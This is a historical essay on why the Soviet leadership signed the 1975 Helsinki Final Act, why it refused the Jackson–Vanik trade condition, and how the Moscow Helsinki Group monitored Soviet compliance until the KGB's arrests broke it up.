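Chernyaev believed that Brezhnev wanted to keep the Soviet system as it was, but also hoped that working with Western governments would avert another world war and bring more trade and foreign capital. Chernyaev thought these two aims could not be reconciled. The Soviet Union did need the economic benefits. *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1975* (Chernyaev, 2015) describes a slowing economy, miserable consumer goods and purchases of Western grain. In September 1975, Chernyaev watched Brezhnev's speechwriters trying to turn the failures of the five-year plan into successes.

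Yet the Final Act did little to meet this need. Basket II contains general promises to encourage trade, but it grants no credits and cuts no tariffs, and a government could buy grain or sell gas without it. Adamishin counts a long-term contract for gas deliveries to Europe among the benefits of the years after Helsinki, though nothing in the Final Act required one. The Soviet leaders wanted Western trade, but they evidently would not accept every condition for it. In January 1975 they had given up a trade agreement with the United States because Congress had attached a condition on emigration.

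The economic motive therefore explains détente as a whole better than it explains the signing. Refusing to sign, after three years of talks that Moscow had asked for, would have damaged Soviet relations with the governments whose banks and firms it needed. Savings on weapons are a weaker explanation. Chernyaev wondered in 1975 whether the leadership would slow the arms race to relieve the economy, but Dometeit notes that within months of the summit the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a new medium-range missile that could reach Western Europe.

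### Domestic law as a safeguard

Gromyko once described a country's internal affairs and laws as "a boundary at the gate of each state", where others must stop. In Adamishin's account, the Soviet leadership's only goal in discussing non-interference was to limit what it had to concede in return for the rest of the document. If Soviet law decided who received an exit visa, a promise to consider applications favourably would require little of the government.

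Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, described the Politburo's response to this argument in his 1995 memoir *In Confidence*. Several members, he recalled, had grave doubts about commitments that might let foreigners interfere in Soviet political life. Gromyko replied that recognition of the post-war borders was the main gain, and that on human rights the government would remain master in its own house. In Dobrynin's account, unlike Adamishin's, the conservatives objected before they gave way, but in both accounts they knew what they were being asked to accept.

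The Final Act was not legally binding, which made this reasoning easier. If Kashlev is right, Gromyko had wanted a binding treaty, and settling for less weakened the promise on borders. But it also weakened the promises on human rights, and officials in Moscow soon took comfort from that.

The leaders could also rely on the KGB. *Chernyaev diary (3 January 1976)* (Chernyaev, 2018) records figures from Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman. In 1975 the country had about 850 political prisoners, 261 of them sentenced for anti-Soviet propaganda. The KGB had summoned and warned another 68,000 people, a practice it called "prophylaxis", and had given similar warnings to more than 1,800 groups and organizations after infiltrating them. The leaders might well have expected the KGB to be able to deal with a few citizens who quoted the Final Act.

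The figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Andropov estimated that hundreds of thousands of people were acting against the regime or would do so in the right circumstances. Chernyaev wrote the entry five months after the summit, so it does not prove what the Politburo had in mind when it approved the text. But anyone who had counted 68,000 warnings would have known that the country had potential dissidents.

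### Did the leaders see the danger?

Adamishin rejects the popular explanation that the Kremlin failed to notice what it was signing. He thinks a conservative majority could not have overlooked such an obvious attempt to undermine the foundations of the system, and he admits he still finds it a mystery how the humanitarian "heresies" got through the Politburo.

Evidence from the time supports him. Chernyaev's entries for 1973 show that some members of the leadership already understood how both Western governments and dissidents at home could use Basket III against Soviet practice. They had reason to think about dissidents that year. The authorities put two of them, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, on trial, and the Western press widely reported interviews with the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In the spring, Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that the Soviets were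 "becoming disquieted" by the direction of the talks and would toughen their position. The Turkish delegation in Geneva observed that Moscow wanted to avoid anything that might weaken the Eastern system "even in the long term". Soviet negotiators also spent many months trying to make Basket III subject to domestic laws and customs, which suggests they thought the promises could do harm.

But another part of Adamishin's account suggests that the hard-liners did not fully understand the Final Act in July. He reports that the trouble for Soviet liberals began after the signing, when the hard-liners' aides read the document attentively that autumn and discovered that it included a principle on human rights. They asked whether this was no longer "our own home affair". They were also surprised to learn that the Soviet Union would have to reunite families and invite observers to its military exercises.

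Members of the Politburo knew that the West wanted human rights in the document and that this was dangerous in principle, but they seem to have underestimated the danger. Few of them are likely to have studied the sixty pages of cross-referenced text, and they could reasonably expect most complaints to come from foreign diplomats, whom they were used to ignoring. Von Saal (2014), in *Хельсинкский процесс и распад Советского Союза* (*The Helsinki Process and the Collapse of the Soviet Union*), argues that the process began to damage the political system immediately after the signing, despite the Soviet leaders' optimism. Dobrynin likewise thought that Gromyko had been wrong to expect so little trouble at home.

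It is therefore hard to maintain that nobody noticed the danger. A weaker version of the theory, that the leaders noticed the danger but underestimated its likelihood, is still tenable, though even that judgment relies partly on hindsight. Until Gorbachev came to power, as von Saal herself writes, the persecuted dissidents were the only people inside the country demanding that the state keep its promises, and the authorities could and did imprison them.

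### Officials who wanted the text

Some of Brezhnev's advisers did not see the human-rights provisions as a drawback. Adamishin describes a small group of officials, some of them well placed, who believed that the country could not develop without respect for human rights and that democratic reform was long overdue. They welcomed any help foreign policy could give in bringing that reform about.

Kovalev was the most important of them in Geneva. Igor Zemskov, his counterpart in Moscow, oversaw the preparations at the ministry and held opposing views. Gromyko liked to pair officials who disagreed. Adamishin's hardest task was persuading orthodox officials to approve Kovalev's "liberal touches". In his memoir, excerpted in a magazine as Kovalev (1995), *Russia and Europe Looking Back on the Helsinki Final Act*, Kovalev recalled how difficult it had been to make concessions on human rights and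 information. He called the Final Act's supporters "renovationists" who had helped to bring the idea of human rights to the Soviet Union.

Both men had reasons to remember it this way, since they later held senior posts under Gorbachev, when the ideas they attributed to themselves had become official policy. Adamishin was also answering Russian politicians who blame the Soviet collapse on the concessions that liberals recommended in 1975. But if he had only wanted to refute that charge, he would hardly have volunteered that he and his friends had hoped to change the system through a foreign treaty. His account of what happened to Kovalev also suggests that the hard-liners saw it the same way at the time.

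Reformers like Chernyaev, who belonged to the free-thinking wing of the party apparatus, expected change to come from above. They were not dissidents, and did not necessarily sympathize with those who were. Chernyaev remained very sceptical of open dissent, despite arguments with a close friend who admired Sakharov.

The reformers told Brezhnev that the West would never sign without human rights as a counterweight. They were right about the negotiations, and because their argument made no appeal to reform, a leader who cared only about the summit could accept it. Their convictions help explain why the Soviet delegation agreed to as much specific wording as it did, but not why Brezhnev or the rest of the Politburo approved the result.

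### The quiet burial

The Politburo, the Council of Ministers and the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the country's formal head of state, at first praised the results of the conference in a joint document. But once their aides had finished reading the Final Act, the hard-liners complained, according to Adamishin, that the "doves" had conceded Basket III to the West in exchange for things the country already had, such as secure frontiers and the existence of East Germany. They also complained that the West had gained loopholes through which it could interfere. Hotta raises a similar question fifty years later.

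The leadership punished Kovalev without publicity and not very harshly, by denying him election to the party's Central Committee. Officials also concluded unofficially that they would have to quietly bury the humanitarian provisions, along with other unwelcome ones, and reminded themselves that these were only moral and political obligations. Soviet newspapers kept printing "human rights" in inverted commas with "so-called" in front.

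Adamishin places this decision after the summit, so it does not by itself show that Brezhnev signed in bad faith. Brezhnev may not have thought much about implementation. While some officials were working out how to ignore a third of the Final Act, other insiders drew different conclusions from it. Chernyaev gave the negotiations surprisingly little space in his diary for 1975, but after the signing he called Helsinki a milestone and thought it "absurd and stupid to continue with communist initiatives", such as the conference of European communist parties on which his department had spent the year. He took the Final Act as a reason for Moscow to stop acting as the headquarters of a world movement.

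### A worked example

A simple example of issue linkage, with invented numbers, shows how much could depend on Moscow's estimate of the risk. In this example, a promise on borders alone is worth +10 to the East and −2 to the West. A promise on human rights alone is worth +5 to the West. It would be worth −30 to the East if somebody pressed it effectively, but Moscow thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of that, so it values the promise at 0.10 × (−30) = −3.

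| Proposal (invented units) | East | West | Result under consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders alone | +10 | −2 | West refuses |
| Rights alone, pressure 10% likely | −3 | +5 | East refuses |
| Both together, pressure 10% likely | +7 | +3 | Both accept |
| Both together, pressure 50% likely | −5 | +3 | East refuses |

The package succeeds only if Moscow thinks the chance of effective pressure is less than one in three. At one in three, the expected loss from the rights promise is 10, which equals the value of the borders. At 50 per cent, the expected loss rises to 15 and the package fails. According to the weaker version of the underestimation theory, Moscow put the chance below one in three when it was actually higher.

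The example gives the borders a fixed value of 10, although Moscow had secured much of this before 1975. If the earlier treaties had already delivered eight of the ten units, the package would be worth 2 − 3 = −1 to the East, and Moscow should have refused it even at the low estimate of the risk. Something else must then have made up the difference. Brezhnev's summit is the obvious candidate. If it was worth another 4 to him, the package would have a net value of 3. The wish to protect détente and trade could also have made up the difference.

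Treating the West's gain as a fixed 5 is also too simple, because a promise on human rights is worth more to the West if pressure succeeds. Suppose the West would gain 10 from effective pressure and nothing otherwise, and puts the chance of effective pressure at 50 per cent. Its expected gain is still 5. But if the West shared Moscow's estimate of 10 per cent, it would expect to gain only 1 from the rights promise and lose 2 on borders, so it would refuse. If Moscow shared the West's estimate, Moscow would refuse. If both sides make the same estimate, they will both accept the package only if that estimate is between 20 and 33 per cent. A wider disagreement about what the promises will do can make agreement easier, because each side expects the deal to favour it.

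The probability also depended on what governments and citizens did after the signing. The Soviet government could lower it by arresting people who invoked the Final Act, and Western governments could raise it by protesting the arrests. Soviet citizens could raise it too, although they had no seat at the negotiations and do not appear in the table.

Finally, the table gives "the East" a single set of preferences. Poland and Romania wanted different things from the conference than Moscow did, and the Soviet leaders disagreed among themselves. A conservative who put the risk at 50 per cent would have scored the package at −5, while Brezhnev, at 10 per cent, scored it at +7. An official like Kovalev might have counted some of the pressure as a benefit, so a higher risk made the package more attractive to him. Averaging their scores would not predict the decision. Every state at the conference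 had a veto under the consensus rule, but the sceptics in the Politburo had little chance of stopping a project the General Secretary had made his own.

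## The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a human-rights condition Moscow refused

On 10 January 1975, less than seven months before Brezhnev signed the Final Act, the Soviet government told Washington that it would not put into force a trade agreement the two countries had signed in 1972. Moscow had wanted the agreement, but it rejected the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which Congress had since passed to make normal tariffs for the Soviet Union depend on whether Soviet citizens could emigrate. The amendment was named after its Democratic sponsors, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik. Soviet diplomats in Geneva were by then negotiating a separate promise about people leaving the country, for the Final Act.

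### The exit tax and the law

In August 1972 the Soviet authorities began charging citizens who wanted to emigrate to non-socialist countries for their state-funded higher education. The fee rose with the level of education, fell with the years since graduation, and could reach several tens of thousands of dollars, according to *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005). A graduate of Moscow State University owed 12,200 roubles, about seven years' average pay. The fee applied to everyone, but in practice it mainly affected Jews who hoped to go to Israel or the United States.

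Negotiators were then finishing the trade agreement, which offered the Soviet Union "most-favoured-nation" treatment. Despite the name, this means the ordinary tariffs that the United States charges most of its trading partners. Washington had withdrawn it from almost all communist countries in 1951, and restoring it required legislation. Jackson and Vanik introduced their proposal in early October 1972, shortly before the two governments signed the agreement. Moscow soon stopped collecting the tax, but Congress still passed the amendment as part of the Trade Act, which Ford signed on 3 January 1975.

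The amendment opens with a reference to "fundamental human rights", but its conditions concern only emigration. A country fails them if it denies its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate, or if it imposes more than a nominal charge on emigration, on exit documents or on people who wish to leave. A country that fails cannot have normal US tariffs, US government credits or guarantees, or a trade agreement with the United States. The rule covered communist countries that lacked normal tariffs in January 1975, including the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and every Warsaw Pact state except Poland. Poland and Yugoslavia were exempt because they already had normal tariffs.

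The president could waive the requirement for a country that fell short if he reported to Congress that a waiver would substantially promote free emigration and that he "has received assurances" about the country's future practices. The waiver authority lasted 18 months at first and then a year at a time, and either house of Congress could vote against an extension. So a Soviet government that wanted the tariffs would have to let an American president announce that it had made promises about its own citizens, and the waiver would come up for renewal every year.

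### Private assurances, public letters

Kissinger spent much of 1974 carrying messages between Jackson and the Soviet leaders. On 18 October he and Jackson exchanged letters setting out what they understood Moscow had accepted. The Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson (1974) released both letters the same day, as *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature*.

Kissinger wrote that "we have been assured" that Soviet officials would not punish people who applied to emigrate, for instance by dismissing or demoting them. Officials would not withhold documents, would handle applications in order of receipt without discrimination, and would leave the education tax suspended. People with security clearances might have to wait, but officials would tell them when they could expect to be eligible. Kissinger gave no total for emigration and only assumed that it would rise from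 its 1973 level and keep rising to match the number of applicants.

Jackson went further in his reply. He wanted people who had seen classified information to become eligible to emigrate within three years, and he named 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance". Kissinger had already agreed that the president would consider Jackson's understandings when deciding on a waiver.

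Gromyko objected to the exchange in a letter dated 26 October, while Kissinger was in Moscow. He wrote that it gave a "distorted impression", that his government had given no assurances, and that fewer people now wished to leave. On 3 December Kissinger warned a Senate committee that Moscow would repudiate any claim of a formal agreement, but he did not mention Gromyko's letter. The Soviet news agency TASS published the letter on 18 December, five days after the Senate approved the trade bill, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. The State Department (1974) replied that afternoon that the understandings still stood and that nobody had agreed on any number of emigrants. The denial of any agreed number is hard to reconcile with Jackson's letter, in which he understood the president to be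 adopting the 60,000 benchmark.

Meanwhile, Congress was reducing what Moscow stood to gain. *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (Dobrynin, 1974) describes the breakfast at which Kissinger received the TASS statement. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, complained that a separate bill would limit government credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, "next to nothing" for two such large countries. Kissinger said he had not known, and shouted at his deputy over the telephone. The Soviet government had hoped for about $8 billion to develop Siberian oil and gas, according to JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S*.

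Kissinger announced the refusal at a news conference on 14 January (Ford Library, 1975). Moscow objected that the 1972 agreement called for an unconditional end to discriminatory tariffs, and that the new law breached the principle of non-interference. Moscow would also repudiate any American statement about Soviet assurances, which made a waiver impossible. Kissinger thought the Soviet leaders had weighed everything they could gain from trade against the intrusion into their affairs. Refusing also saved them some money, because they owed no further payments on their wartime lend-lease debt unless they received normal tariffs.

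### What the emigration figures can show

The yearly departure totals below are based on the demographer Mark Tolts's *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (2021). Each total adds his column for people who went to Israel to his column for those who went elsewhere, mostly to the United States. The figures include non-Jewish relatives.

| Year | Emigrants (thousands) | Year | Emigrants (thousands) |
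|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | 1980 | 21.5 |
| 1971 | 13.1 | 1981 | 9.5 |
| 1972 | 31.7 | 1982 | 2.7 |
| 1973 | 34.8 | 1983 | 1.3 |
| 1974 | 20.6 | 1984 | 0.9 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 1985 | 1.2 |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 1986 | 0.9 |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 1987 | 8.2 |
| 1978 | 28.9 | 1988 | 19.0 |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 1989 | 68.9 |

Critics of the amendment cite the emigration figures in the left-hand column, which rose from 1,000 to almost 35,000 a year while Nixon and Kissinger raised the subject quietly, and had fallen to 13,200 by the year the amendment became law. But most of the fall came in 1974, when departures dropped by 41 per cent and Congress had not yet passed anything. To blame the amendment for that drop, critics would have to show that the threat of the law reduced emigration in 1974 after failing to do so in 1973.

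Supporters of the amendment can point to 1973, when a record number of people left and Moscow suspended the education tax while the proposal was before Congress. The suspension was a real concession, but Moscow may have given up little, since a KGB study from that year, described by The Forward, found that only 13 per cent of the early emigrants had a college education. The tax may, however, have kept other graduates from applying.

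After January 1975 the law barely changed, and the Soviet Union went without normal tariffs for the next fifteen years. Over the same period, annual emigration rose to 51,400, fell below 1,000 and then rose to almost 69,000. A constant condition cannot by itself explain such large swings. Relations between the superpowers explain some of them, but the timing of the collapse after 1979 is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation. Soviet leaders decided to reduce emigration in the summer of 1979, according to American researchers cited in JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, whereas the collapse is usually blamed on the quarrel over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December.

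The number of people who wanted to leave also varied. In February 1975 Gromyko told Kissinger that fear of another war in the Middle East and disappointing news about living costs were discouraging Soviet Jews from going to Israel. He had a motive to say this, since his government was refusing exit visas to people who had applied for them. Tolts's figures still give some support to his claim about Israel, because the share of emigrants who went elsewhere rose from 7.5 per cent in the first half of the 1970s to about half in 1976–77. They give less support to his claim that people had lost interest in leaving, because departures more than tripled between 1976 and 1979.

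American officials may have helped keep the 1975 figure low, in a way that neither camp had in mind. The day after the announcement, Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller had lunch at the Soviet embassy. According to Dobrynin (1975), in *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States*, both advised Moscow not to increase emigration for the time being, because an increase would encourage the opponents of détente. They preferred to keep it at the current level, which they knew was well below the previous year's. The record needs some caution, because Dobrynin, as ambassador, had reasons to report that the administration was on his side. If it is accurate, the administration was asking Moscow not to allow the increase in emigration that Congress had legislated for.

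Jewish emigration did not pass Jackson's benchmark of 60,000 until 1989, under Gorbachev. The United States granted the Soviet Union its first waiver on 29 December 1990, after 185,000 people had left for Israel in a single year. The prospect of a waiver may have been one of Gorbachev's reasons for opening the border, but he had many others, and the emigration totals don't show how much each one mattered.

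### Sakharov's case and Kissinger's

Sakharov supported the amendment at some personal risk. In an open letter to Congress in September 1973, he argued that defending the right to emigrate was not interference in Soviet affairs, because the right rested on international law. Without it, he said, there could be no mutual trust. He feared a détente in which the West accepted Soviet rules and helped a closed country grow stronger. He thought that abandoning the amendment under Soviet pressure would betray the people trying to leave.

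Jackson's aide Richard Perle later explained that Jackson also chose emigration over other rights because he thought a government whose citizens could leave would have to give them a life that made them want to stay. JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* reports that after the refusal Jackson still held that American economic power "should be pressed into the service of human rights". He added that Moscow had wanted the 1972 agreement less for trade than for subsidized American capital. If so, Congress was setting the terms of its lending rather than obstructing ordinary commerce.

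Kissinger said he shared the senators' objective and disagreed only about methods. He said the administration had pressed for emigration privately and, "for a time, not ineffectively". When Ford signed the act, he complained that other sovereign nations could only find such language "objectionable and discriminatory". Once Moscow refused the condition, the whole penalty was in place, so Washington had no tariff benefit left to withdraw when emigration fell further in the early 1980s. It could still offer one if emigration rose.

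The critics have a strong case about the Soviet Union in 1975, but the amendment did not fail everywhere. Romania obtained a waiver on 24 April 1975, three months after Moscow's refusal. Hungary followed in 1978 and China in 1979. Members of Congress introduced eleven resolutions to end Romania's waiver in the decade after 1975, but none passed. Romania renounced the arrangement in 1988.

Such a law is also hard to end, because only Congress can release the countries it covers. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) reports that the amendment still applied to eight countries in December 2023. They included Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, although American administrations had certified both as compliant every year since 1997 and much of their Jewish population had long since left.

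### Why Moscow refused one and signed the other

| | Jackson–Vanik amendment | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has obligations | Communist states without normal US tariffs | All thirty-five signatories, under the same text |
| Content | Free emigration and no exit tax, with 60,000 visas a year in Jackson's letter | Human rights in general, and detailed promises on family reunification and visits, without totals |
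| If a state falls short | It loses tariffs and credits unless the president grants a waiver | Other states question it at a review meeting |
| Who wrote it | The US Congress | Diplomats of all the signatories, by consensus |
| What Moscow would gain | Normal tariffs and limited credits | Confirmed frontiers and a summit |

The amendment's subject matter was not why Moscow refused it. By Christmas 1974 Soviet negotiators in Geneva had accepted a text on family reunification, and the practices in Kissinger's letter are close to it in spirit.

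The penalty for breaking the condition is not enough to explain why Moscow refused it. A country that accepted the condition and then broke it would lose its credits and reduced tariffs, but Moscow gave these up at once by refusing. It could have accepted, sold what it could for 18 months and ended up little worse off than before, apart from the lend-lease payments. Moscow would not accept a yearly public examination by a foreign legislature. Romania's communist government did accept one, but Romania was not a superpower, and the $300 million limit on credits applied to the Soviet Union by name.

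The credit limit probably affected when Moscow made its objection public. Gromyko had objected to the letters in October, before Congress settled the limit, but Moscow kept his protest private until the limit was about to pass. Still, a larger sum might not have changed Moscow's answer. Dobrynin reports that Jackson's office soon suggested raising the limit to $1 billion, and that he, Dobrynin, confirmed to Kissinger that this would not be enough unless the rest of the law changed. Dobrynin was bargaining, but his position matches Gromyko's first letter.

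The most persuasive explanation for why Moscow refused the trade condition but accepted the Helsinki commitments is who set the terms, and when. Moscow had signed a trade agreement in 1972 that promised normal tariffs without conditions, and Congress then added a human-rights condition and reduced the credits. Soviet diplomats had no part in drafting the law. In Geneva they had a veto, the text formally bound the West as well, and it included a principle on non-intervention that they could set against the one on human rights. They were also still making concessions for an agreement they did not yet have. On 27 January, less than three weeks after refusing the trade terms, Brezhnev urged Ford to do everything possible to finish the conference, in a letter quoted in *Concluding CSCE, January 1975–July 1975*.

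This explanation cannot be certain, since the two instruments differed in almost every respect. One conversation comes close to isolating a single difference, the numerical target. On 16 February 1975 Kissinger met Gromyko in Geneva and asked for "some informal understanding, not part of the record", that emigration would return to about 35,000 a year. That would have removed the publicity and any formal role for Congress, and left only the number. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Gromyko still refused, saying "There is no figure in any form about the future." He may have been thinking of what had happened to the last private understanding. But the refusal suggests that a numerical target was itself a serious obstacle, and the Final Act's promises on families set no such target. Earlier the same evening, Gromyko had asked Kissinger to help conclude the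 European conference by April.

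## The Moscow Helsinki Group

In August 1975 Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Final Act, as the signatories had agreed to do. Earlier documents of this kind had appeared only in small special editions. The humanitarian articles stunned many readers, who had never heard that their government had international obligations on human rights, according to *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*, a chapter of Alexeyeva's (1984) history of Soviet dissent. People soon began quoting the Final Act to officials who had turned down their requests.

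On 12 May 1976 Lyudmila Alexeyeva and ten other dissidents turned this habit into an organization. At a press conference that Sakharov called in Moscow, they announced a "Group to Assist the Implementation of the Helsinki Agreements in the USSR", soon known as the Moscow Helsinki Group. The physicist Yuri Orlov led the group. It was a monitoring group, a private body that records and reports breaches of the Final Act.

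### Why Orlov chose the Final Act

Orlov had twice tried to address the Soviet leadership directly. In 1956 he criticized the party at his institute, lost his job and moved to Armenia for fifteen years. In 1973, back in Moscow, he wrote to Brezhnev proposing reforms, beginning with the abolition of press censorship (National Security Archive, *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov*, 2020), and lost his job again. He concluded that Soviet leaders would listen to their citizens only through an intermediary whose opinion they valued. The United Nations had not served as one; an earlier dissident group had appealed to it constantly and never received an answer.

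Most human-rights activists thought the Final Act was a step back from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But Orlov saw that it gave foreign governments a reason to act as intermediaries, because it made human rights part of an agreement meant to keep the peace. Brezhnev had signed it himself, at a summit he was proud of, and *Pravda* had printed it, so anyone could quote it from the party's own newspaper. The Belgrade review meeting, due in 1977, gave the group an audience and a deadline.

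The founders chose a name that offered help to the authorities. They wanted to stress their loyalty and readiness to co-operate if the government took its obligations seriously, according to the US Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981). One founder, Malva Landa, joined with a reservation. She thought the group's call for citizens of other countries to set up similar bodies ignored how different a Soviet group's position would be.

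### From a complaint to a broadcast

The group set out its method in its founding declaration, which appears in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Moscow Helsinki Group* (1976). The *Chronicle* was an underground bulletin that Moscow dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand. The group would concentrate on Principle VII and Basket III. It would accept written complaints from Soviet citizens about their own experience, keep the signed originals, and send summaries to the public and the heads of all the signatory states. It would also collect other information and assess how reliable it was. Its members had no access to official records and could not investigate everything themselves. In the gravest cases, such as forced psychiatric treatment or the removal of children from religious parents, they would ask foreign governments to form international commissions to check the facts on the spot.

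The group's first report, dated 18 May, concerned the trial of Mustafa Dzhemilev, a campaigner for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland. The group argued that his sentence contradicted Principle VII and also Principle VIII, on the self-determination of peoples, so it had already gone beyond the clauses in its declaration. Expecting an objection under Principle VI, it wrote that non-intervention protects the laws and customs of sovereign states and not "lawlessness disguised by falsification". On this reading, a government that had rigged a trial could not use Principle VI to reject foreign criticism of it.

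Alexeyeva typed and edited many of the early reports and wrote some, according to the National Security Archive's *In Memoriam Lyudmila Mikhailovna Alexeyeva* (2018). The group first tried to mail them to the embassies, but the authorities intercepted the letters. Foreign journalists then carried the reports to newspapers and governments at the group's request, as she told The Moscow Times (2020).

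Western radio stations broadcast the group's reports back into the Soviet Union in Russian and other local languages. The fifth report described how the authorities took children away from Baptist and Adventist families who taught them religion. Alexeyeva writes that millions of Soviet citizens learned of the practice from the radio. The broadcasts also brought the group new complaints. Believers of many faiths travelled to Moscow to see the group, and so did people from places where nobody had heard of any independent activity. Ivan Kareysha, from a village in the Vitebsk region, came because his collective farm had expelled him for complaining about local officials.

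### The reports

The group issued 195 numbered documents, the last of which announced the group's closure. The periods below follow the index in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Publications and Statements* (2021).

| Period | Document numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 1976 – January 1977 | 1–19 | 19 |
| March – November 1977 | 20–25 | 6 |
| November 1977 – October 1978 | 26–68 | 43 |
| December 1978 – December 1979 | 69–116 | 48 |
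| 1980 | 117–151 | 35 |
| 1981 | 152–190 | 39 |
| February – September 1982 | 191–195 | 5 |

The drop in 1977 followed the arrest of Orlov and two other members. Ten people joined the group after its founding, and they soon produced reports faster than the founders had. The KGB therefore needed several years of arrests to stop the group's work.

A Chronicle of Current Events' *Helsinki Group Output, August 1976* (1976) lists the reports that followed the one on Dzhemilev's case, which dealt with blocked post and telephone calls, the conditions of political prisoners, separated families and religious households. Later reports covered the right to live where one chooses, emigration, fair trials, the rights of ethnic groups, and social and economic rights. The group also sent the review meetings proposals for better checks on compliance. Some reports were very local, such as one on Ilynka, a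 village where the authorities had seized invitations from Israel that residents needed to emigrate.

### Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia

The first people to answer the group's appeal lived in other Soviet republics. Alexeyeva dates the Ukrainian Helsinki Group to 9 November 1976, the Lithuanian group to 1 December, the Georgian to 14 January 1977 and the Armenian to 1 April. None was a branch of the Moscow group. Their members came mainly from national movements, which cared about language, culture or independence as well as individual rights, but they used the Moscow group's method and relied on the same clauses of the Final Act. Similar associations appeared in Poland and Czechoslovakia.

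More specialized bodies formed around the Moscow group, including a Christian committee for the rights of believers and a Working Commission on the political use of psychiatry. Alexeyeva thinks this coalition was the result nobody had expected. In 1968, she notes, 70 per cent of those who signed protests against political trials lived in Moscow. But 73 per cent of those who signed protests against the arrests of the group's members in 1977–78 lived outside Moscow, where signing was more dangerous.

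The psychiatric commission had the clearest successes. It first took up the cases of four men whom the authorities had confined again in late 1976, and it soon obtained the release of all four. Another case took two years. Alexeyeva attributes these successes partly to two decades of earlier work and partly to foreign psychiatrists, who had examined emigrants who had been held in Soviet hospitals and found them sane. In 1977 an international psychiatric congress in Honolulu accepted the commission's evidence and condemned the Soviet Union. The monitors had the support of foreign psychiatrists, who could test their claims and whose respect Soviet psychiatrists wanted. Even so, the KGB arrested the commission's last active member in February 1981.

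### How the KGB saw the group

Andropov had described the problem of dissent in a report that the KGB (1975) sent to the party's Central Committee on 29 December 1975, four and a half months before the group was founded. Chernyaev took the figures in his diary from this report but copied them slightly inaccurately. Andropov's figures were 860 people in labour colonies for grave crimes against the state, excluding those in psychiatric hospitals, and 63,108 "prophylactic" warnings between 1971 and 1974. The National Security Archive (2006) explains that after a warning, the KGB kept a file on the person that stayed inactive until their next sign of dissent.

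Andropov was answering French and Italian communist leaders who had criticized Soviet treatment of dissenters. He argued that the KGB should continue as before, because a concession of principle would "inevitably lead to additional demands unacceptable to us". The "hundreds of thousands" of potential enemies he described were largely wartime collaborators, former nationalist guerrillas and others with compromising pasts. He did not mention the Final Act, but he promised to stop dissidents who tried to work "from legal positions", as Orlov was about to do.

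The KGB reacted to the new group within three days. On 15 May 1976 officers detained Orlov in the street and read him a formal warning. TASS told foreign readers that he was trying to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity, and it changed the group's name to an "Organization for Checking" Soviet observance. Sakharov and the physicist Valentin Turchin thought TASS did this because it would have been embarrassing to attack people who were offering to assist.

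Andropov first reported on the group to the Central Committee six months later, in the KGB's *About the Hostile Actions of the So-called Group for Assistance of Implementation* (1976), dated 15 November. Apart from the insults, his description of the group's method largely matches the founders' own. He said members collected information about "alleged violations", passed it to the signatory governments and hoped for pressure from Western opinion. He added that Orlov had asked an American diplomat for official recognition and had urged that governments use the reports at Belgrade. He wrote that the KGB was taking steps to "compromise" the members and end their activities.

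Investigators then searched homes in Moscow and Ukraine and took archives and drafts. In a memorandum of 5 January 1977, published as the KGB's *Stopping Helsinki Groups* (1977), Andropov and the procurator-general, Roman Rudenko, wrote that the groups "inflict serious political damage on the Soviet state". They also claimed the searches had found weapons, foreign currency and pornography. They did not say in whose homes, and such finds would have suited the plan to compromise the members.

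In their next proposal, *How to halt Helsinki Groups*, dated 20 January, Andropov and Rudenko (1977) explained why they had given up on warnings. They wrote that the leading dissidents ignored warnings out of "total confidence in their own impunity" and in Western support. They expected protests from the West and from some communist parties, but wrote that "we have no other choice" because the groups were setting a dangerous example. They hoped that prosecutions would also influence events in Czechoslovakia and Poland.

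They tried to limit publicity. Mykola Rudenko, the leader of the Ukrainian group, who shared a surname with the procurator, would be investigated in Donetsk rather than in Kiev, where he lived. Tomas Venclova, a Lithuanian member, would be allowed to make the trip to the United States he had applied for. Orlov would remain free during the investigation unless his actions forced the KGB to arrest him. The Central Committee's Secretariat took up the plan on 25 January. In February the KGB nevertheless arrested Orlov, along with Mykola Rudenko, his Ukrainian colleague Oleksa Tykhy, and Alexander Ginzburg, who managed a fund for political prisoners. In March it arrested Anatoly Shcharansky, a campaigner for Jewish emigration.

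Some people in the West blamed these arrests on open American sympathy for the dissidents, while many in Moscow blamed President Carter for not being firm enough. The State Department publicly declared its admiration for Sakharov on 27 January, but Andropov and Rudenko had proposed the prosecutions a week earlier, so the statement cannot have prompted their proposal. It may have contributed to the decision to arrest Orlov, which their plan was meant to avoid.

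### Orlov's trial

The Moscow City Court tried Orlov over four days in May 1978 under Article 70 of the Russian criminal code, which punished agitation aimed at subverting or weakening the Soviet regime. The fullest account is A Chronicle of Current Events' *Yury Orlov’s 1978 trial*. The prosecution called fifteen witnesses, and the court summoned none of the witnesses the defence had requested.

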